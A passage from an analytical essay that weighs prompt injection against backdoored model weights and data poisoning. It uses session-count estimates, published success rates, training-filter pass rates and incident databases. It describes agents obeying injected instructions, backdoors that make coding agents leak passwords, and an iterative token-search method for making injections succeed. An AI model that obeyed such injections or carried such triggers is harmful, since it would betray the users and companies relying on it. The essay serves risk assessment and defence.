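| Backdoor with a common trigger | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 5,000 |

Altered weights can therefore do less harm than manipulated context. The backdoor with the rare trigger affects a sixtieth as many sessions as the web page. Someone who heard that the weights were compromised and multiplied all 10 million sessions by 50% would expect 5 million affected sessions, a million times the correct number. That calculation is right only for a change that needs no trigger, such as one that makes the model worse at everything.

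Measured injection rates are lower than those in the table. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 1 in 124,000. They also had 13 models summarise pages containing injections. Smaller models followed the injections up to 8% of the time when given the page as plain text, but only 0.2–1.1% of the time when the input kept the page's structure. If each of the 10 million sessions read one random page from this collection, about 81 would encounter an injection and at most six or seven would follow it.

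Real agents don't choose pages at random, and a serious attacker would try to rank highly in searches or email the victim directly. Many of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found came from site owners who wanted to detect AI bots or keep them away from their content. The estimate of six or seven is for the background level of injection on the web, and a targeted campaign could far exceed that level.

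### Repair time, copies and harm per session

If the operator blocks the injected page after three days, the page will have affected 900 sessions. The backdoor with the rare trigger would need 180 days to affect as many, which is plausible if nobody notices it. The common trigger affects 5,000 sessions a day, so users would probably complain quickly, leaving the attacker less time. If the company withdrew the checkpoint after two days, the total would be 10,000, compared with 1,825 for a rare trigger that worked for a year.

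Injections can also last. About 81% of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found in the main crawl came from the site's own operator, who has no reason to remove them.

If other companies run copies of the weights, repairing the original doesn't end the incident. Suppose 200 companies run copies of the model with the rare trigger, each with 100,000 sessions a day. That adds 20 million daily sessions, of which the backdoor affects 10. If the developer repairs its own product after 30 days, the backdoor will have affected 150 sessions there, but it will affect another 3,650 if the copies stay in use for a year. INSS (2026), an Israeli security think tank, warns that one poisoned release can compromise hundreds of downstream systems. The number of systems alone is a poor measure of risk, though, because some may have little traffic and others may have weakened the backdoor by further training.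 An injected page can also reach many products at once, even if they use different models.

The total harm is the number of affected sessions multiplied by the average loss in each. If the injected page costs each of its 300 victims $10, the loss is $3,000. If the rare backdoor makes five coding agents hand over company passwords, and each theft costs $100,000, the loss is $500,000. But an injection that stole the same passwords would cost just as much per session, because the loss per session depends mainly on what the agent has permission to do. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint considers an AI that can only summarise pages low-risk, and one that can send emails, run commands or make payments a high-impact target.

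### Published rates that answer a different question

SQ Magazine includes a 94.4% success rate for injection attacks among its statistics on data poisoning. At best, this is the chance that an attack works on a model that encounters it. It doesn't measure how often models encounter such attacks or whether anyone has changed their weights. A reader who took it as the chance that a model is poisoned would conclude that nearly every model in use had been compromised.

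Test conditions also raise these rates. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a method that adds random tokens to an injection, keeps those that make success more likely, and repeats this until the attack works. The resulting success rates help estimate what a persistent attacker could achieve, but they are too high for an average injected page.

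The risk estimate also depends on the number of attempts. Hu and colleagues' 92.7% was the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. Using that figure for the common trigger would give 9,270 affected sessions, while their per-answer rate of 50.9% would give 5,090.

People also misread the finding that 250 poisoned documents can be enough. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, writes that no more than 250 tampered documents can open a backdoor in a large language model, without limiting this to the models and the attack that the researchers tested. For a deployed model, the chance of success is

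P(success) = P(enough documents enter training) × P(the model learns the backdoor) × P(the backdoor survives post-training)

where each probability assumes that the previous step has happened. Souly and colleagues' result for 250 documents concerns only the middle step, for a backdoor that produces gibberish. With invented values of 20%, 100% and 5%, the overall chance would be 1%. Fortune (2025) did report the researchers' caution that this behaviour was unlikely to pose significant risks in frontier models.

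The number may not apply to other attacks either. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack through fine-tuning data that worked equally well with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 and with 4,000 out of 10,000. The researchers conclude that the attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned examples. That comparison alone doesn't prove their conclusion, since 2,000 examples may already have been more than the attack needed.

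### From planted pages to poisoned models

Counting planted web pages as poisoned models skips all three steps. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates the first step for an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. The researchers found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 web pages. They simulated planting their own text in these comments and put the pages through the software and filters used for Dolma 3, an open training set. The text extractor kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters:

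0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker who tried pages at random would therefore succeed on about 0.13% of them and need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comments. An attacker who targeted only pages with comments would succeed about 4% of the time and need about 6,300 pages. Even then, counting every planted comment as a poisoned training document would overstate the number of poisoned documents by a factor of 25.

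These estimates come from one set of filters, and the researchers didn't test whether real websites would block the comments. The planting method also matters a great deal. Text in automated advertisements almost never reached the training data, because it doesn't appear in the plain text the crawler saves.

The researchers then trained small models on text that favoured one company over a competitor. When this text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, it raised the largest model's preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points. Clean instruction tuning cut that increase to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept more of the effect, with its increase falling from 18.6 points to 7.4. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, but their attack planted a command rather than a preference. A forecast for one kind of poisoning may therefore be wrong for another.

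### What incident databases count

Counts of real incidents are hard to substitute for these calculations because the main databases count different things. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from contributors and includes alleged harms and near misses, while the OECD's monitor groups news articles about the same event, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). In March 2026, the AI Incident Database had 1,366 incidents drawn from 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

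Some databases use optional schemes for classifying causes. One records who or what caused an event, whether it was intentional and when it happened. Timing can't reliably distinguish manipulated context from compromised weights, because an attacker can alter weights in a server's memory after release. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that nobody has applied any of these schemes to the full AI Incident Database, and that it remains unclear whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. For example, a backdoor that harmed customers of 50 companies could count as one incident or 50.

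Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 records about AI agents and separated real harm from demonstrations:

| How the event came to light | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack seen in use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

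More than half of the records are disclosures or demonstrations, and only five of those involved real harm. What researchers choose to study also affects the totals. The main analysis covers 336 cases where a generative AI agent acted, and Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red is the first source for 75 of them. Kumar and colleagues say their data can't be used to estimate failure rates, since nobody knows how many agent runs went well. But their registry records how an attack began, so it is more useful than the general databases for working out whether text or a model file was responsible.

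*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compares a survey of about 29 practitioners with 6,639 public records. The practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it ranked twelfth in the records, with a plausible range from fourth to eighteenth. This doesn't show that injection is rare, because about 95% of the records come from databases of software vulnerabilities. One such record describes a single flaw, regardless of how often attackers have used it, if ever.

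Lambros and Wilson couldn't estimate how many cases of data and model poisoning their records had missed, so the category's place in their combined ranking depends on the survey alone. The category also includes both manipulated context and compromised weights. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covers manipulated pretraining, fine-tuning and embedding data. Embedding data often belongs to a retrieval index, and a poisoned document there reaches the model through its context. Even a complete count of the category therefore wouldn't show how many models have compromised weights.

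These totals therefore can't show whether injection or weight-level compromise is more common. That comparison would require each record to include where the fault was, the evidence for that, and whether anyone was harmed.

### No confirmed compromise of a widely deployed model

As of early December 2026, no developer or independent investigator appears to have publicly confirmed that an attacker compromised the weights of a widely deployed language model. Researchers have altered copies of open models to show that such an attack is possible.

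Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* says the company found no figure in any survey or analyst report it checked for how often data poisoning happens. The usual examples don't help to estimate that frequency. INSS lists Tay first among its four "real-world" cases of data poisoning, although there is no public evidence that Tay's weights changed during its 16 hours online. Vectra AI points to malware that researchers found in May 2026 in the top trending model repository on Hugging Face. Malware in a repository can harm anyone who runs it, but it doesn't show that the model's weights were altered.

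The closest candidate concerns DeepSeek-R1. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report that the model dropped its restrictions, without searching the web, when prompted to recall how Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, "liberates" models and then to liberate itself. They infer that DeepSeek had trained R1 on Pliny's public collection of jailbreaks, and call this a real case of data poisoning.

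R1 may well have learned about Pliny in training. But the prompt also asks the model to drop its restrictions, and that could have worked without any knowledge of Pliny. An easy test would be to send the same prompt many times with an invented name. If the invented name worked just as often, Pliny's jailbreaks would not explain the result. If only the real name worked, that would be good evidence that something in the training data mattered. It would not be good evidence that anyone had planted it there to change the model, because DeepSeek could have collected a public web page in an ordinary training run. Figueroa and Pliny offer no confirmation from DeepSeek and no comparison with a model trained without the jailbreaks.

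### Which risk should come first

The case for putting injection first is that people are already attempting it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection techniques, lists thirteen named incidents disclosed between 2024 and 2026. Google scanned public web pages and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gave no count, and most of what it found looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. This is strong evidence that people are trying injection, but weaker evidence that it is already doing widespread damage.

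People who worry more about compromised weights argue that successful attacks would stay hidden. Banerjee points out that victims are reluctant to publicise sabotage and that we never hear about the most successful operations. INSS adds that many detectors do little better than chance under realistic conditions.

The less likely a compromise is to become public, the less the lack of confirmed cases proves. If each compromise has an independent chance d of becoming public, the chance that k of them all stay hidden is (1 − d)^k. If d is 50%, the chance that five compromises all stay hidden is about 3%. If d is 10%, it would take 28 compromises to bring that chance down to about 5%, and if d is 1%, it would take nearly 300. Because nobody knows d, the public record can't rule out a substantial number of hidden compromises, but the difficulty of detecting them isn't evidence that any exist.

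A business that uses a model through an API should prioritize defending against prompt injection, because attackers are already trying it and the business can control what its agent reads but can't inspect the weights. A developer whose checkpoint will run in hundreds of other products has good reason to protect its weights and training data before anyone confirms an attack, because it can't recall the copies later. Both can reduce the harm by limiting what their agents can do. For example, an agent that can't make payments won't send money to an attacker, whether the instruction comes from a web page or a backdoor.
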